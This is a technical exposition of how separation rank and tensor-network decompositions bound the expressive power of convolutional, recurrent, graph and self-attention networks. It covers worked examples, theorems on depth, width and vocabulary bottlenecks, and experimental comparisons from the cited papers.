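The graph comes from physics, where researchers call it a tensor network. The state of N quantum particles with M levels each has a coefficient tensor of order N. Physicists divide the particles into two groups and call the singular value decomposition of the resulting matricization the Schmidt decomposition. They call the number of nonzero singular values, which equals the matricization rank, the Schmidt rank or Schmidt number. A value of 1 means that the groups are not entangled. Physicists more often use the entanglement entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is σᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squares, because it reflects how evenly the singular values are spread. The two products of ten factors above both have Schmidt rank 1,024, but their entropies are 0.56 and 6.93. *When AI meets quantum information* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes tensor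 networks as a bridge between quantum many-body physics and machine learning, and later work also measures entanglement in data.

### A rule for choosing the cut

To prove a lower bound, we want a cut on which the comparison network has low rank for all weights and the other network has high rank. If the comparison network is shallow, its rank is at most Z on every cut, so we can choose the cut based on the deep network alone. The best cut separates inputs that the deep network combines first and makes the two groups equal in size, since the rank cannot exceed M to the power of the smaller group's size. For recurrent networks, which read their inputs in order, the useful cut separates the start of the sequence from the end.

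When both networks are deep, the cut has to separate inputs that one network combines early and the other combines late. Take the function

(1 + x₁x₅)(1 + x₂x₆)(1 + x₃x₇)(1 + x₄x₈).

With M = 2, a circuit that first pools the pairs (1, 5), (2, 6), (3, 7) and (4, 8) needs two channels per layer and 58 weights to compute the function. When inputs 1–4 index the rows and inputs 5–8 index the columns, the function's matrix is the 16×16 identity. A circuit that pools neighbours can only produce a matrix of rank at most min(r₂, r₁, r₀², 16) under this split, so it needs r₂ ≥ 16, r₁ ≥ 16 and r₀ ≥ 4, which requires at least 848 weights. With N inputs, its last hidden layer needs 2^(N/2) channels. Both circuits have the same depth, so the exponential gap comes entirely from the order of pooling.

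There are too many cuts to try them all. Sixteen inputs already allow 6,435 divisions into equal halves. The minimum-cut bound is easy to compute for each candidate, because taking logarithms turns the product of edge sizes into a sum, which standard network-flow algorithms can minimise. If the bound is small, the rank across that cut is low for every choice of weights. If it is large, we still have to show that the rank can be high, either by finding weights that achieve it or by using Levine and colleagues' lower bound.

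A low rank on one cut means that the function is a sum of a few products across that cut. Another cut may still have full rank, so a small shallow network may be unable to compute the function. A compact deep network requires low rank on more than one cut, but not on every cut. Suppose the inputs are merged along a binary tree, and the cut between each group in the tree and all other inputs has rank at most k. A general HT decomposition, in which pooling may combine any two channels, can then reproduce the tensor exactly with at most k channels at each location.

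## Applying the method to other depths, connections and network types

The steps of the proof for the shallow and deep circuits also work for many other pairs of networks, but the cut, and often the form of the tensor, changes from case to case.

### Intermediate depths

Cohen and colleagues also compare circuits whose depth lies between the two extremes. Their truncated circuit has L₂ hidden layers. Each layer except the last pools neighbouring locations in pairs, and the last layer multiplies all remaining locations together. The truncated circuit is the shallow circuit when L₂ = 1 and the full deep circuit when L₂ = L.

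For N = 16 and L₂ = 2, the first hidden layer forms eight pairs of patches and the second multiplies all eight. If the second layer has Z channels, the coefficient tensor is

A = Σ w(γ) · P₁(γ) ⊗ P₂(γ) ⊗ … ⊗ P₈(γ), summed over γ = 1, …, Z,

where each P is a tensor for one pair. We can treat a pair as a single mode with M² values. Each P then becomes a vector, and the formula becomes a CP decomposition with Z terms. Any cut that keeps the pairs intact therefore gives a matrix of rank at most Z.

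The best such cut sends alternate pairs to the rows, which means patches 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10, 13 and 14. A circuit with three or four hidden layers and r ≤ M channels per layer can reach a high rank on this cut:

1. The first convolution gives channel α the vector e_α at every location, and the second passes each channel on unchanged. In channel α, every group of four patches then has the tensor e_α ⊗ e_α ⊗ e_α ⊗ e_α.
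2. The third convolution adds the r channels. With the group's first pair as rows and its second pair as columns, the sum is a matrix with r ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is r.
3. The remaining pooling multiplies the four groups, which gives rank r⁴.

For the general theorem, let r be the smaller of M and the smallest number of channels in the first L₂ hidden layers of the deeper circuit. For almost all weights of the deeper circuit, a circuit with only L₂ hidden layers needs at least

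r^(2^(L − L₂))

channels in its last hidden layer to compute the same function. (The last lines of the published proof give the exponent as L − L₂, but this is a slip.) As before, the theorem still holds if the deeper circuit shares its weights, and circuits below this size cannot approximate the function arbitrarily well. For N = 16 and M = r = 10, the numbers are:

| Hidden layers | Channels in the last hidden layer | Weights, with ten channels in every earlier layer |
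|---|---|---|
| 4 (the original circuit) | 10 | 3,010 |
| 3 | at least 10² | 6,500 |
| 2 | at least 10⁴ | 811,600 |
| 1 | at least 10⁸ | about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |

Each further layer we remove squares the number of channels needed, so this number grows doubly exponentially with the number of missing layers. But removing only the last layer of the full circuit requires just a small increase in channels.

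Removing one layer can require far more channels in a shallower circuit than in a deeper one. The exponent 2^(L − L₂) is the number of locations at which the first missing convolution would have acted, and each location contributes a factor of r. With N = 1,024 and r = 10, the tenth convolution acts at two locations, so going from ten hidden layers to nine requires 10² channels. The third convolution acts at 256 locations, each covering four patches, so going from three hidden layers to two requires 10²⁵⁶. Cohen and colleagues take this as support for pooling over small windows, because large windows leave few locations after a few layers.

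### Overlapping windows

Most convolutional networks use filters that cover several neighbouring locations and move one location at a time, so their windows overlap. In *On the Expressive Power of Overlapping Architectures of Deep Learning*, Sharir and Shashua extend the arithmetic circuit to such windows. Each layer multiplies weighted sums from all the locations in a window. Since a patch belongs to several windows, later layers can multiply it by itself. The comparison therefore uses grid tensors, with templates that make the matrix F invertible.

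The cut separates the left half of the image from the right half. A circuit with square, non-overlapping windows has rank at most the number of channels in its last hidden layer, as with the top–bottom cut. Overlapping windows can combine the two halves much earlier.

A row of four inputs shows how this works. Let the window cover three positions and move one step at a time, and let values beyond the end of the row count as 0. At each position j, channel 1 is the constant 1 and channel 2 is x_j·x_(j+2). Adding the channels gives 1 + x₁x₃ and 1 + x₂x₄ at the first two positions and 1 at the other two. The next pooling multiplies all four values, which gives

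(1 + x₁x₃)(1 + x₂x₄).

When inputs 1 and 2 index the rows and inputs 3 and 4 index the columns, the matrix of this function is the 4×4 identity. A circuit that pools neighbours without overlap therefore needs four channels in its last hidden layer.

In an H×H image, a window wider than H/2 can pair every location in the left half with the location H/2 steps to its right. If the windows move one step at a time and every layer has at least 2M channels, this gives full rank, M^(N/2), for almost all weights.

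Smaller filters need several layers to reach across the image. The general bound depends on the first layer whose values each depend on a region wider than H/2. Let S be the distance between neighbouring regions at that layer, and let T be the smallest width above H/2 that we can get by shrinking the filters. The rank is then at least D raised to the power

⌊(H − T)/S + 1⌋ · ⌈H/S⌉,

where D is the smaller of M and half the smallest number of channels up to that layer. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down and ⌈ ⌉ round up.

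In a network that alternates 5×5 filters with 2×2 pooling on a 32×32 grid of patches, the region behind one value has width 5 after the first filter, then 6, 14, 16 and 32 after the following layers. The width first exceeds 16 at the third filter, where S = 4 and T = 17, so the exponent is 4 × 8 = 32. With M = 64 and at least 128 channels per layer, a non-overlapping circuit needs at least 64³² channels. Sharir and Shashua give a simpler bound of 64²⁰ for all such networks with H ≥ 20. This bound also covers networks that replace each 5×5 filter with two 3×3 filters in a row, which have the same reach.

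Conversely, an overlapping circuit can reproduce any non-overlapping one with the same strides. Setting the unwanted weights to 0 and the corresponding constants to 1 ensures that the extra factors have no effect.

To test the effect, Sharir and Shashua trained ordinary networks with ReLU and max pooling on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each network had five blocks, each with a B×B filter followed by 2×2 pooling. They made the training images harder to fit by shifting and flipping them or by changing their colours. With shifts and flips, networks with B = 1 needed more than 2,048 channels to match the training accuracy of networks with B > 2 and 64 channels. With colour changes, no network with B = 1 matched even the smallest overlapping network, which had B = 2 and 16 channels.

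Overlapping networks with the same number of weights had about the same accuracy whatever their filter size, although the bound rises steeply with B. The poor results with B = 1 may also have another cause. These networks share their weights across locations, so rearranging the four pixels in any of the first 2×2 windows never changes the output. Filters with B > 1 remove this restriction, and the experiment does not separate that effect from the effect of rank.

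### Connections between dilated networks

Each filter in a dilated convolutional network combines values spaced apart in a sequence. In the network behind WaveNet, Google's audio model, each filter combines two values, and the gap between them doubles with each layer, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on. With L layers, each output depends on the last N = 2^L inputs.

The gaps determine the order in which the network combines its inputs. For N = 4, gaps of 1 and then 2 first combine input 1 with 2 and input 3 with 4, then join the two pairs. Gaps of 2 and then 1 first combine input 1 with 3 and input 2 with 4. Each order gives a different HT decomposition of the grid tensor.

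*Boosting Dilated Convolutional Networks with Mixed Tensor Decompositions* (Cohen, Tamari and Shashua, 2017) studies two such networks that run side by side, exchange half their channels at an intermediate layer, and add their outputs at the end. The paper bounds the rank on every cut for filters that multiply, when each layer has r channels. We cover the row inputs with the largest groups in the tree that contain only row inputs, and do the same for the column inputs. The rank is at most r to the power of the number of row groups or the number of column groups, whichever is smaller. For almost all weights, it is at least r to the power of the number of row groups that the tree joins directly to a column group, not counting the final join.

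Take N = 16 and let inputs 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 13 and 14 index the rows. In all three trees below, the two bounds agree:

| Order of combination | Groups that cover the row inputs | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1; 3; 5; 7; (9, 10); (13, 14) | r⁶ |
| Gaps 2, 1, 8, 4 | (1, 3); (5, 7); 9; 10; 13; 14 | r⁶ |
| First order within inputs 1–8, second order elsewhere | all eight separately | r⁸ |

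The connected network can compute functions of the third type. After two layers, both networks have combined the same groups of four inputs, so they can exchange results for these groups. Either network alone would need r^(4/3) channels to reach rank r⁸. Adding the two networks' outputs without an exchange at most doubles the rank, which makes little difference when N is large.

Reordering the gaps within blocks of k layers, instead of two, raises the power from 4/3 to 2/(1 + 2^(1 − k)), which approaches 2 as k grows. The connected network uses half its channels to imitate the mixed order, so the lower bound for a single network is

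(r/2)^(2/(1 + 2^(1 − k))).

With 128 channels in each of the two connected networks, this is 256 channels for k = 2, 777 for k = 3 and 1,626 for k = 4. The count for k = 2 equals the connected network's total, so the advantage is substantial only for larger k. With 1,626 channels, a single network has about 80 times as many weights per layer as the connected one. The gap is almost quadratic in the number of channels, whereas overlapping windows give an exponential gap. Proving the almost quadratic gap requires tighter rank bounds than those in the earlier work on pooling windows.

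The theorem allows every join in the tree to have its own weights, while dilated networks in practice use the same filter at every time step. It also applies only when the joins use products.

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea with ReLU networks on TIMIT, a collection of 6,300 spoken sentences with each speech sound labelled. The networks had to assign each sound to one of 39 classes or to a class for everything else. Each network had 12 layers with 32 channels each and took 4,096 audio samples as input, about a quarter of a second. The second network swapped the gaps of neighbouring layers. Cohen and colleagues started with no connections, then connected the networks at layer 2, then also at layer 4, and so on. Their graph of the results shows that accuracy improved as the number of connections increased, with no extra weights or computation.

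The theorem explains little of this improvement. For 32 channels and k = 2, the bound is only 41 channels, and it does not rise when we add further connections. The experiment shows that connections can help, but this may be because of how the networks train.

### Recurrent networks as tensor trains

With each new input, a recurrent network updates a state, which is a vector of r numbers. Khrulkov, Novikov and Oseledets (2017), in *Expressive power of recurrent neural networks*, analyse a network in which each new state entry is a weighted sum of products. Each product multiplies an entry of the old state by a representation function of the new input. For each index value d, the weights at step t form a matrix G_t(d), and the coefficient tensor is

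A(d₁, …, d_N) = G₁(d₁) · G₂(d₂) · … · G_N(d_N).

In the tensor train (TT) decomposition, the first factor is a row and the last is a column, so the product of all the factors is a single number.

A network with r = 2 can compute the familiar function (1 + x₁x₂)(1 + x₃x₄) as follows:

1. After input 1, the state is (1, x₁).
2. After input 2, one entry of the state is 1 + x₁x₂ and the other is 0.
3. After input 3, the state is (1 + x₁x₂) times (1, x₃).
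4. After input 4, the output is (1 + x₁x₂)(1 + x₃x₄).

This pattern gives an identity matrix on the odd–even cut for any even N. Its rank is min(M, r)^(N/2), and almost all tensor trains of width r have at least this rank. Khrulkov and colleagues conclude that a shallow circuit needs at least that many channels to compute the same function. Conversely, a recurrent network needs only Z state entries to reproduce a shallow circuit with Z channels, with each entry storing the running product for one channel.

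The chain and the tree also differ from each other, but by less. A group of neighbouring inputs in the middle of a chain connects to the rest at two points, each with r numbers, so an HT decomposition needs at most r² channels to reproduce a tensor train of width r. Reproducing a general HT decomposition with r channels can require a tensor train of width up to r^(log₂(N)/2). For r = 10 and N = 1,024, these limits are 100 and 100,000.

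The theorem allows different weights at every step, but ordinary recurrent networks reuse the same weights so they can process sequences of any length. Khrulkov and colleagues conjecture that the result still holds if all steps except the first and last share their weights. They tested 1,000 random tensors with N = 6 for each combination of M from 2 to 10 and r from 2 to 20, and found no exceptions.

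A slightly weaker result is easy to prove. One state entry means "empty", and each of the others stands for one index value. The shared matrix G(d) maps the empty state to entry d, entry d back to the empty state, and every other entry to 0. The product of the matrices is then 1 if d₁ = d₂, d₃ = d₄ and so on, and 0 otherwise. This gives rank min(M, r − 1)^(N/2) with shared weights, and the argument with minors extends it to almost all shared weights.

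Khrulkov and colleagues trained recurrent and shallow networks on CIFAR-10, using 8×8 patches and four representation functions. If the patches do not overlap, each image has 16, and the bound is 4⁸ = 65,536 channels for r ≥ 4. In practice, the recurrent network's advantage in training accuracy was only polynomial. Its best test accuracy was 45%, compared with 20% for the shallow network. Khrulkov and colleagues suggest that the functions needed for natural images may belong to the exceptional set of measure zero. They add that training may fail to find good weights, and the shallow networks sometimes did worse with more channels.

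### Stacked recurrent layers

Recurrent networks can also have several layers, each taking the states of the layer below as its inputs. Levine, Sharir and colleagues examine how the number of layers affects the connection between the start and the end of a sequence in *On the Long-Term Memory of Deep Recurrent Networks* (2017). In their recurrent arithmetic circuit, each layer computes weighted sums of its old state and of its new input, then multiplies the two results entry by entry. All time steps share the same weights.

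The cut assigns the first N/2 inputs to the rows and the last N/2 to the columns. In a one-layer network, the first half affects the output only through the r state entries at the midpoint. The output is a weighted sum of these entries, with weights that depend on the second half, so its separation rank is at most r, however long the sequence is.

A second layer changes this because it receives the first layer's state at every step. In the second half of the sequence, each of these states is a weighted sum of s₁, …, s_r, and the second layer multiplies N/2 of them together. The output therefore contains products of N/2 factors, each chosen from s₁, …, s_r. For r = 2 and N = 4, there are three such products: s₁², s₁s₂ and s₂². In general, the number is the binomial coefficient

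C(r + N/2 − 1, N/2).

The second layer's own state at the midpoint contributes another r numbers, so the separation rank is at most r times this coefficient.

Levine and colleagues prove that, for almost all weights, the separation rank is at least this coefficient with r replaced by min(M, r). As with overlapping windows, the two-layer network can multiply an input by itself, so their proof uses the grid tensor, whose rank on this cut is at most the separation rank. For M = r = 10, the separation ranks are:

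| Inputs N | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | at least 55 |
| 8 | 10 | at least 715 |
| 16 | 10 | at least 24,310 |
| 32 | 10 | at least 2,042,975 |

A one-layer network needs at least as many channels as the number in the last column to compute the same function. For a fixed number of channels, this bound grows only as a power of the sequence length, roughly N⁹ when r = 10. This is much slower than the exponential bounds for shallow circuits.

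For three or more layers, Levine and colleagues conjecture a higher bound. They replace N/2 in the binomial coefficient with C(N/2 + L − 2, L − 1), where L is the number of layers, and cap the result at M^(N/2). If the conjecture holds, a three-layer network with N = 16 and M = r = 10 would reach the full rank of 10⁸. The proven bound for three layers is the same as for two.

Experiments tested recurrent networks of one to three layers on two artificial tasks. The networks used a standard additive update with a nonlinear activation, and orthogonal matrices to make training on long sequences easier. In the copying task, the network had to reproduce 30 characters from a 32-letter alphabet after a delay. At every network size, measured by the amount of arithmetic, networks with more layers could handle longer delays. In the similarity task, the network had to decide whether the two halves of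 a sequence matched everywhere, in half the positions or nowhere. In one comparison, a three-layer network solved this task for sequences of length 120, while a one-layer network of the same size managed only length 40.

*Depth Enables Long-Term Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ziv, 2020) extended these experiments with another type of orthogonal network. In the similarity task, three layers handled sequences of length 1,350, compared with 270 for one layer. The benefit was much smaller on images of handwritten digits, which the network read one pixel at a time in a scrambled order. A three-layer network with 167,000 weights classified 97.2% correctly, compared with 96.8% for a one-layer network with 187,000 weights. Depth clearly helped on tasks that require comparing distant inputs, increasing the sequence length the networks could handle by a factor of three to five, but the theorem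 for products does not predict these factors.

### Graph networks

A graph network takes a graph as input, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Each vertex has a feature vector, which each layer updates by combining it with the vectors of the vertex's neighbours. *On the Ability of Graph Neural Networks to Model Interactions Between Vertices* (Razin, Verbin and Cohen, 2023) analyses networks in which each layer applies the same weights at every vertex and then combines the resulting vectors by multiplying them entry by entry. To make a prediction for the whole graph, the network multiplies the final vectors of all vertices in the same way and takes a weighted sum of the product's entries.

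Here the cut divides the vertices into two groups. The boundary consists of all vertices that have a neighbour in the other group. In a network with L layers, information from across the cut first reaches the boundary and can then spread for L − 1 more steps. Let w be the number of walks with L − 1 steps that start at the boundary, where a step may also stay at the same vertex. Each walk represents one way for a boundary value to enter the final product. Razin and colleagues prove that the separation rank is at most

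r^(4w + 1)

for a network with r channels. For almost all weights, they also prove a lower bound that increases with the number of walks, but it counts only walks from certain parts of the boundary.

The rank therefore depends on more than the number of links across the cut. For example, a three-layer network can operate on a graph made of two groups of ten vertices with a single link between them. If the twenty vertices form a chain, nine two-step walks start at each of the two boundary vertices, so w = 18. If all the vertices within each group are linked to each other, 112 such walks start at each boundary vertex, so w = 224. The upper bound on the separation rank is r⁷³ for the chain and r⁸⁹⁷ for the fully linked groups.

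Razin and colleagues tested this with standard graph networks that do not multiply their inputs. Each graph contained patches of two images, and the network had to decide whether the images belonged to the same class. The networks were more accurate when the links gave the cut between the two images more walks.

They also derived an algorithm that removes links from large graphs to reduce computation. For each vertex, it considers the cut between that vertex and all others and counts the walks from the boundary. It then repeatedly removes the link whose loss leaves the smallest of these counts as high as possible. A faster version uses only the number of neighbours. For each link, it takes the endpoint with fewer neighbours, and it removes the link for which this number is largest, which protects vertices that have few links left. On several citation networks, the algorithm preserved accuracy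 better than random removal and established methods for thinning out graphs.

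## Applying the method to self-attention

Self-attention is the central operation of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the network. A self-attention layer lets every position draw on any other, with a strength that depends on the inputs, whereas convolutional and recurrent networks combine their inputs in a fixed order. Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, used separation rank to study how a self-attention network should divide its parameters between depth and width.

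### A network without softmax

An attention layer multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The inner product of the query at position i with the key at position j is the score for that pair. The softmax function turns the scores for position i into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the output at position i is the sum of all the values, weighted by these numbers. A layer does this in H parallel "heads", each with its own matrices. A small ReLU network then processes each position separately, and normalization steps rescale the vectors.

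Levine and colleagues remove the softmax, the ReLU and the normalization. With queries qᵢ, keys kⱼ and values vⱼ, one head then computes

yᵢ = Σ (qᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ, summed over j = 1, …, N.

Each term multiplies a query, a key and a value, so the output is a polynomial of degree 3 in the inputs. The next layer multiplies three such polynomials, which gives degree 9, and L layers give degree 3^L.

The simplest case has width 1, one head and all weights equal to 1. Let S = x₁² + … + x_N². At position 1, one layer computes x₁S, two layers compute x₁S⁴ and three compute x₁S¹³. L layers compute x₁S^C, where C = (3^L − 1)/2. To find the separation rank, we split S into a sum over the row inputs and a sum over the column inputs. Multiplying out the power gives C + 1 terms, so the ranks for one, two and three layers are 2, 5 and 14.

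Levine and colleagues prove that the simplified network has the same separation rank on every cut of the inputs into equal halves, because each layer sums over all positions in the same way. For convolutional networks, by contrast, the choice of cut was very important.

Two earlier experiments lend some support to the simplifications. A transformer that ran all its attention layers before all its ReLU layers predicted text almost as well as one with the usual order, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 18.82 compared with 18.63. In another study, a transformer without softmax normalization matched the standard one on almost all the artificial tasks tested. Neither experiment removed all three operations at once.

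### Two upper bounds on the rank

If we write out all L layers, the output becomes a chain of C sums over positions. We can split each sum into a part for the row inputs and a part for the column inputs, as with S above. If we multiply out and count the terms, we find that the rank is at most (d + H)^C.

This bound is reasonable for wide networks but poor for narrow ones. With width 1, one head and three layers, it gives 2¹³ = 8,192, but the rank is 14 because most of the terms it counts can be combined.

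For narrow, deep networks, Levine and colleagues count monomials instead. A monomial is a single product of input numbers, so its separation rank is 1. The sums over positions let them group monomials by the total power of each of the d coordinates. They then count the possible lists of d powers and the ways to divide each power between the two sides of the cut. No power exceeds 3^L, so each of these two counts is at most about (3^L)^d, and the separation rank is at most roughly their product, 3^(2dL).

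### A lower bound from entrywise powers

The lower bound uses a grid tensor, because attention multiplies an input by itself. Levine and colleagues choose explicit weights and templates and look at part of the resulting matrix:

1. The first layer adds up the input vectors, so every position holds the same vector. On the chosen part of the grid, this vector combines a unit vector u that depends only on the row with a unit vector w that depends only on the column.
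2. The weights multiply w by the imaginary unit i. The sum of the squared entries of u + iw is then 1 − 1 + 2i(u · w), so only the inner product of u and w remains.
3. The later layers raise this number to higher and higher powers. After L layers, each entry of the matrix is a constant times (u · w)^p, with p = 3^(L − 2).

The vectors u and w have D = (d − H)/2 entries, because the construction needs the other coordinates for bookkeeping. The matrix of inner products u · w therefore has rank at most D. Raising every entry to the power p increases the rank. For D = 2 and p = 3,

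(u₁w₁ + u₂w₂)³ = u₁³·w₁³ + 3u₁²u₂·w₁²w₂ + 3u₁u₂²·w₁w₂² + u₂³·w₂³.

This has four terms, each a function of the row times a function of the column, so the rank can rise from 2 to 4. In general, the number of terms is the binomial coefficient C(D + p − 1, p), which also appeared in the bound for stacked recurrent layers.

To show that the terms are independent, Levine and colleagues build the vectors from powers of a single number Ω. The determinant is then a polynomial in Ω whose highest power comes from only one term, so it cannot cancel. The argument with minors extends the result to almost all weights. Although the construction uses imaginary numbers, the result holds for almost all real weights, because a polynomial that is nonzero at a complex point is nonzero at almost all real points.

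In the convolutional arithmetic circuit, pooling multiplies functions of different inputs, which leads to a Kronecker product and multiplies the ranks. An attention layer instead multiplies functions of the same inputs, so the matrices are multiplied entry by entry and many of the resulting terms coincide. With D = 10, the Kronecker product of three copies of a rank-D matrix has rank 1,000, but the entrywise product has rank at most 220. For 81 copies, the ranks are 10^81 and at most about 7 × 10^11. The width therefore limits how much each additional layer can increase the rank.

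### The threshold at log₃ of the width

Levine and colleagues prove one theorem for networks whose depth L is below log₃ d, where d is the width, and another for deeper networks. In the shallower networks, the logarithm of the rank grows exponentially with depth but only in proportion to the logarithm of the width. In the deeper ones, the base-3 logarithm of the rank lies between about ½dL and 2dL when L is large.

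For a width of 750 and two heads, the threshold is 6.03 layers and D is 374. The binomial coefficient gives these lower bounds:

| Layers | Power p | Rank at least about |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 374 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.8 million |
| 4 | 9 | 4 × 10^17 |
| 5 | 27 | 7 × 10^41 |
| 6 | 81 | 10^91 |
| 7 | 243 | 10^178 |
| 8 | 729 | 10^305 |
| 9 | 2,187 | 10^460 |
| 10 | 6,561 | 10^629 |

At four layers, doubling the width multiplies the bound by about 500, while adding a layer multiplies it by about 10^24. The exponent more than doubles with each layer at first, then its increase gradually settles towards about 178 per layer, with no sharp break at six layers.

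We can use the six-layer figure to bound the width of shallower networks. A three-layer network with two heads has rank at most (d + 2)^13, so it needs a width of about 10 million to compute the same function. A two-layer network needs a width of about 6 × 10^22. For four layers, the required width is only about 190, so the theorem does not rule out a four-layer network of the original width. It cannot do so because the upper and lower bounds on the rank are too far apart. For the six-layer network itself, the upper bound is about 10^669.

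Above the threshold, depth and width play similar roles in the product dL, but the number of parameters grows faster with width. A transformer has about 12Ld² parameters, so doubling the depth doubles their number and doubling the width quadruples it. If we keep the number of parameters fixed and use four times as many layers, the width halves and dL doubles. The leading term would then still be larger for the deeper network. But the two bounds on the exponent differ by a factor of four, so they do not show which network has the higher rank.

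Levine and colleagues prove that in this regime a shallower network of polynomial width can have a higher separation rank than the deep one. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such a network can also compute the deep network's function.

### Experiments with language models

To test the theory, Levine and colleagues trained ordinary transformers, with softmax, ReLU and normalization, to predict the next token in English text. The networks had 6 to 48 layers and 1 million to 600 million parameters. Earlier experiments by Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that, beyond six layers, performance depended almost entirely on the number of parameters.

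The new experiments showed a more complicated pattern. At small sizes, a deeper network did no better than a shallower one with the same number of parameters, and sometimes did worse. At larger sizes the deeper network won. For each depth, Levine and colleagues estimated the width at which the next greater depth began to do better:

| Layers | Compared with | Width at the transition | Parameters, in millions |
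|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 214 ± 6 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 18 | 308 ± 12 | 14 |
| 18 | 24 | 436 ± 20 | 41 |
| 24 | 30 | 572 ± 12 | 94 |
| 30 | 36 | 824 ± 16 | 244 |

The logarithm of the transition width grows almost linearly with depth, as the theory suggests. The fitted line is ln d = 5.039 + 0.0555L, with R² = 0.998.

The slope, however, does not match the theorem. A threshold at L = log₃ d means that each additional layer triples the transition width, whereas the fitted line increases it by less than 6%. For 24 layers, the theorem's threshold corresponds to a width of 282 billion, compared with the measured 572. All the measured transitions therefore lie in the regime where the theorem gives depth no clear advantage. The experiments support an exponential relation between width and depth, but they do not confirm the threshold. The theory also does not predict that a network can be too deep,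 as Levine and colleagues acknowledge.

They then used the fitted line to recommend shapes for much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 family:

| Parameters | GPT-3 family, layers × width | Recommended, layers × width |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 × 768 | 23 × 555 |
| 1.3 billion | 24 × 2,048 | 42 × 1,550 |
| 6.7 billion | 32 × 4,096 | 54 × 3,150 |
| 175 billion | 96 × 12,288 | 80 × 13,500 |
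| 1 trillion | – | 95 × 30,100 |

By this rule, the smaller GPT-3 models were too shallow and the largest was too deep. Levine and colleagues estimate the uncertainty at about 20% of the predicted model size for 100 layers. That estimate assumes the line remains straight. The largest measured transition is at 244 million parameters, so the trillion-parameter recommendation extrapolates by a factor of about 4,000.

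### The vocabulary bottleneck

A transformer converts tokens into vectors with an embedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each column's length is the network's width, d, so the matrix's rank cannot exceed d or the vocabulary size. *Which Transformer architecture fits my data?* (Wies, Levine and colleagues, 2021) shows that this rank limits the benefit of width.

The proof again counts monomials. If the embedding matrix has rank 257, the d numbers at each position are weighted sums of 257 independent quantities. The embedding is linear, so the network's output is still a polynomial of degree 3^L in these quantities, and the number of monomials depends on 257 instead of d. In the upper bound, the product dL becomes L times the smaller of d and the embedding rank, up to logarithmic factors. For L above log₃ d, a matching lower bound holds for almost all weights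 if the rank exceeds the number of heads. With a vocabulary, proving the lower bound also requires the number of inputs to tend to infinity, although Wies and colleagues conjecture that far fewer inputs are enough.

If the embedding rank is 257, widening a network from 257 to 1,028 multiplies the parameters by about 16 but leaves the leading term of the bound unchanged. Keeping the width at 257 and using the same number of parameters for 16 times as many layers makes that term 16 times larger.

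Vocabulary size could explain why image models were often much deeper and narrower than language models. An earlier study concluded that the best ratio of depth to width was about ten times larger for images and mathematics than for language. Some image models treated each colour intensity as a token and so had a vocabulary of only 256, whereas language models typically had about 30,000 tokens.

Wies and colleagues tested this explanation on text alone, comparing networks of 24 and 48 layers with vocabularies of 257, 500 and 2,000 tokens. The deeper networks began to do better at smaller network sizes when the vocabulary was smaller. With 500 tokens, they began to do better when the 24-layer network had a width of about 408. With 2,000 tokens, they had no advantage at the sizes tested.

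A smaller vocabulary also splits text into shorter pieces, so a network with a fixed number of inputs processes less text at a time. To rule out this explanation, Wies and colleagues kept the vocabulary at 2,000 and limited only the embedding rank, to 500. The deeper network then overtook the shallower one at a width of 504. This is good evidence that the rank matters. It also shows that a deeper network can become preferable without any change in the type of data, but it does not exclude a further effect of the data itself.

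In another experiment, a 12-layer network with a width of 680 and an embedding rank of 16 did only as well as a full-rank network with 25% fewer parameters. Google's language model ALBERT had a similar ratio of embedding rank to width (128 to 4,096).

The same reasoning applies to bottlenecks inside the network. Google's T5 model with 11 billion parameters had a width of about 1,000, but its attention heads together used about 16,000 dimensions. The bounds depend on the smaller number, so most of the extra dimensions should add little. Wies and colleagues matched the performance of networks with the same ratio of 16 and 30 to 70 million parameters, using about 55% of the parameters. They conclude that T5 could have performed as well with about 6 billion parameters, though this is a projection from much smaller networks. A later version of T5 removed the bottleneck.

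### Depth and width in recent language models

More recent work confirms that a transformer can be too deep for its size, but casts doubt on the logarithmic rule. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained 30 transformers with up to about 7 billion parameters. The best shapes among their larger models were all shallower than the fitted line recommends for similar sizes:

| Parameters | Depths tried | Best shape | Shape from the fitted line |
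|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 billion | 12, 24, 48, 64, 80 | 24 × 1,792 | 42 × 1,550 (1.3 billion) |
| About 3 billion | 16, 24, 40, 56, 72 | 40 × 2,432 | 47 × 2,110 (2.7 billion) |
| About 7 billion | 32, 64 | 32 × 4,096 | 54 × 3,150 (6.7 billion) |

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. At 1 billion parameters, the loss (the average prediction error that training minimises) was 2.821 with 24 layers, 2.839 with 48 and 2.978 with 80. At 7 billion, Fahim and Karim tested no depths between 32 and 64 layers. They used the same peak learning rate for every shape and trained each network only once. They also report the size of the 64-layer model as 7.08 billion parameters in one place and 6.38 billion in another.

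Fahim and Karim propose a logarithmic limit on depth of about 2.43 ln d, where d is the width. For comparison, the theorem's threshold is 0.91 ln d, and the fitted line of Levine and colleagues is 18 ln d − 91. Fahim and Karim's own data do not fit their limit well. At a width of 2,432, the limit is 19 layers, but the best model with about 3 billion parameters had 40.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, find a different rule. They fitted a formula for the loss, with separate terms for width, depth and amount of data, to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study the effects of model size and data. The width term falls as d^(−0.98) and the depth term as L^(−1.2 ± 0.3).

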